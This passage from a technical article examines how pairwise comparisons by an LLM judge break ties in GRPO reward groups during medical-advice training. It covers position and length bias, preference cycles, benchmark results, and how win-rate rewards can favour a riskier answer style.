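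Groups whose rewards differ keep their usual advantages. The software does not rescale the new advantages for tied groups, so a tied group with one accepted pair has an average squared advantage of 0.25, a quarter of the usual value. This avoids the spread that a full ranking forces on a group. Comparing the tied groups in both orders added only about 5 per cent to the number of judge calls.

In one case, the judge had marked two responses as meeting all seven criteria, one of which required a dose rate of 2.14 millirem per hour. One response had confused seconds with hours and arrived at 7,690. When the judge compared the two responses directly, it preferred the correct one, whichever came first. Comparison can therefore expose errors in the judge's verdicts on the criteria, as well as differences that the checklist does not cover.

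Such cases were rare. Over the whole run, 847 of 15,456 groups tied, which gave 3,388 pairs. The judge rated the two responses the same in 2,923 pairs, changed its preference with their order in 314, gave invalid answers in 31 and preferred the same response in both orders in 120. Only 90 groups received a signal, about 11 per cent of the tied groups and 0.6 per cent of all groups. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the share of tied groups that received a signal rose to 31 per cent, so many of the "same" verdicts may reflect a weak judge rather than equal quality.

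### Can 90 groups explain the result?

The table shows how the trained models scored. The medical average covers six benchmarks, and the general average covers WritingBench, GPQA-Diamond and IFEval:

| Training | Medical average | General average | HealthBench-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.98 | 70.59 | 6.30 | 87.25 |
| Yes/no, criteria from one model (three runs) | 47.51–48.93 | 71.72–73.46 | 23.56–26.02 | 80.59–82.81 |
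| Yes/no, criteria from all three models | 49.26 | 64.69 | 32.71 | 45.29 |
| Three states | 51.51 | 62.96 | 36.40 | 44.36 |
| Three states and comparisons in tied groups | 51.76 | 74.27 | 38.98 | 74.68 |

Comparisons barely changed the medical average but raised the general average by 11.3 points. Nearly 90 per cent of that rise comes from IFEval, where the score was 30 points higher than with three states alone. The model forgot less about following instructions during training, but did not become better at it than it was before training.

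Zhu and colleagues point out that the lead was already 15 points at update 349 and held at every later checkpoint. That rules out a fluke in the last checkpoint, but each variant was trained only once, so all its checkpoints come from the same run. Three runs with yes/no verdicts and no comparisons kept IFEval scores above 80. The two runs that fell to about 45 both used the criteria from all three models, and nobody knows how often such a run collapses.

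The gradients add to the doubt because they were larger with comparisons than without in 432 of 483 updates, although only 77 updates contained any signal from comparisons. An early change can affect all later updates, but so can any other small difference between two runs. Another variant used pairs chosen by the same rule in a separate loss, Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. It scored only 17.47 on HealthBench-Hard. Small additions to training were therefore accompanied by very large changes in score, both up and down.

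Repeating both runs with several seeds would settle most of this. A further run could give +1 and −1 to randomly chosen responses in the same number of pairs, which would show whether the judge's preferences matter or only the extra updates do. It is well established that comparing tied groups adds little overhead, but the 11-point gain still needs confirmation.

### Position, style and cycles

The same experiment shows why it matters to judge each pair in both orders. Excluding "same" verdicts and invalid answers, the judge's two verdicts conflicted in 314 of 434 pairs. Random choices would conflict in only about half, so position probably influenced many of these verdicts. If each pair had been judged in only one order, all 314 could have entered training as preferences.

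Judging each pair in both orders does not remove a preference for style. Suppose a judge prefers longer answers so slightly that rounding hides it, and two equally good answers both get a 4 when scored separately. In a direct comparison nothing else separates them, so the longer one always wins, in both orders, and the win rates rank a group of equally good answers by length. In Zhu and colleagues' run, the longer response won exactly 60 of the 120 accepted comparisons, so length alone did not decide them. Developers would have to test separately for preferences about tone, layout or confidence.

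Verdicts can also form cycles. A judge may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity. In a group of only these three, each response would win once and all would tie. In larger groups, cycles bring the win rates closer together. If a judge decided all 28 comparisons among eight responses by coin toss, the variance of the win rates would average a third of what a strict order gives.

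Standard GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the standard deviation, so random verdicts produce a full-sized update. Motwani and colleagues subtract only the mean, which preserves the difference and makes contradictory verdicts count for less. The case for dropping the division is stronger here than with scores, because win rates already have the same unit in every group.

### When the reward depends on the group

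Win rates also change what the model learns to maximize. A response's reward depends on the other responses, which the model being trained also wrote. If every comparison has a winner, the average win rate in a group is always 0.5, however good the model becomes. Motwani and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the reward can't drift upwards while quality falls. But developers also can't use the average training reward to measure progress, so they need a separate test.

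They show when training on win rates should still raise quality. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between two responses to the same prompt, and $q$ the chance that the judge prefers the better one. For a small, idealized update of strength $\eta$, the average quality rises by about

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and pairs. The gain is zero if the responses are equally good or the judge guesses, and negative if the judge tends to prefer worse responses. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two responses differ by 0.2 on average, and the judge is right 70 per cent of the time whatever the size of the difference. The expression in the average is then 0.04. A better judge and more varied responses both help, but a longer list of forced verdicts on equal responses does not.

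The proof assumes that training can change the probability of each response separately. A real model often chooses an approach before it is clear how good the response will be. Suppose a cautious style always produces an answer that scores 7, while a bold style scores 8 in 60 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest. The cautious style has the higher average score (7 against 5.2), but the bold style wins 60 per cent of the comparisons between them. In a group with four responses of each style, the expected win rates are 0.56 for bold and 0.44 for cautious. If the model can control only the style, training on win rates makes it use the bold style more often and lowers its average score, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

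This objection is serious for medical advice, where a rare bad answer can outweigh many small improvements. In this example, rewards based on the scores themselves favour the cautious style, whether or not they are divided by the standard deviation. Graded comparisons can too. If, on the scale of Jia and colleagues, an 8 against a 7 earns 1 and a 1 against a 7 earns −2, the bold style averages −0.2 against the cautious one.

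Another option is to compare every response with a fixed set of reference answers written before training. The reward then does not depend on the rest of the group, and a rising average means that the model beats the references more often. Fixed references do not correct the preference for bold answers if the verdicts record only wins and losses. The responses also tie again once the model beats all the references on most prompts.
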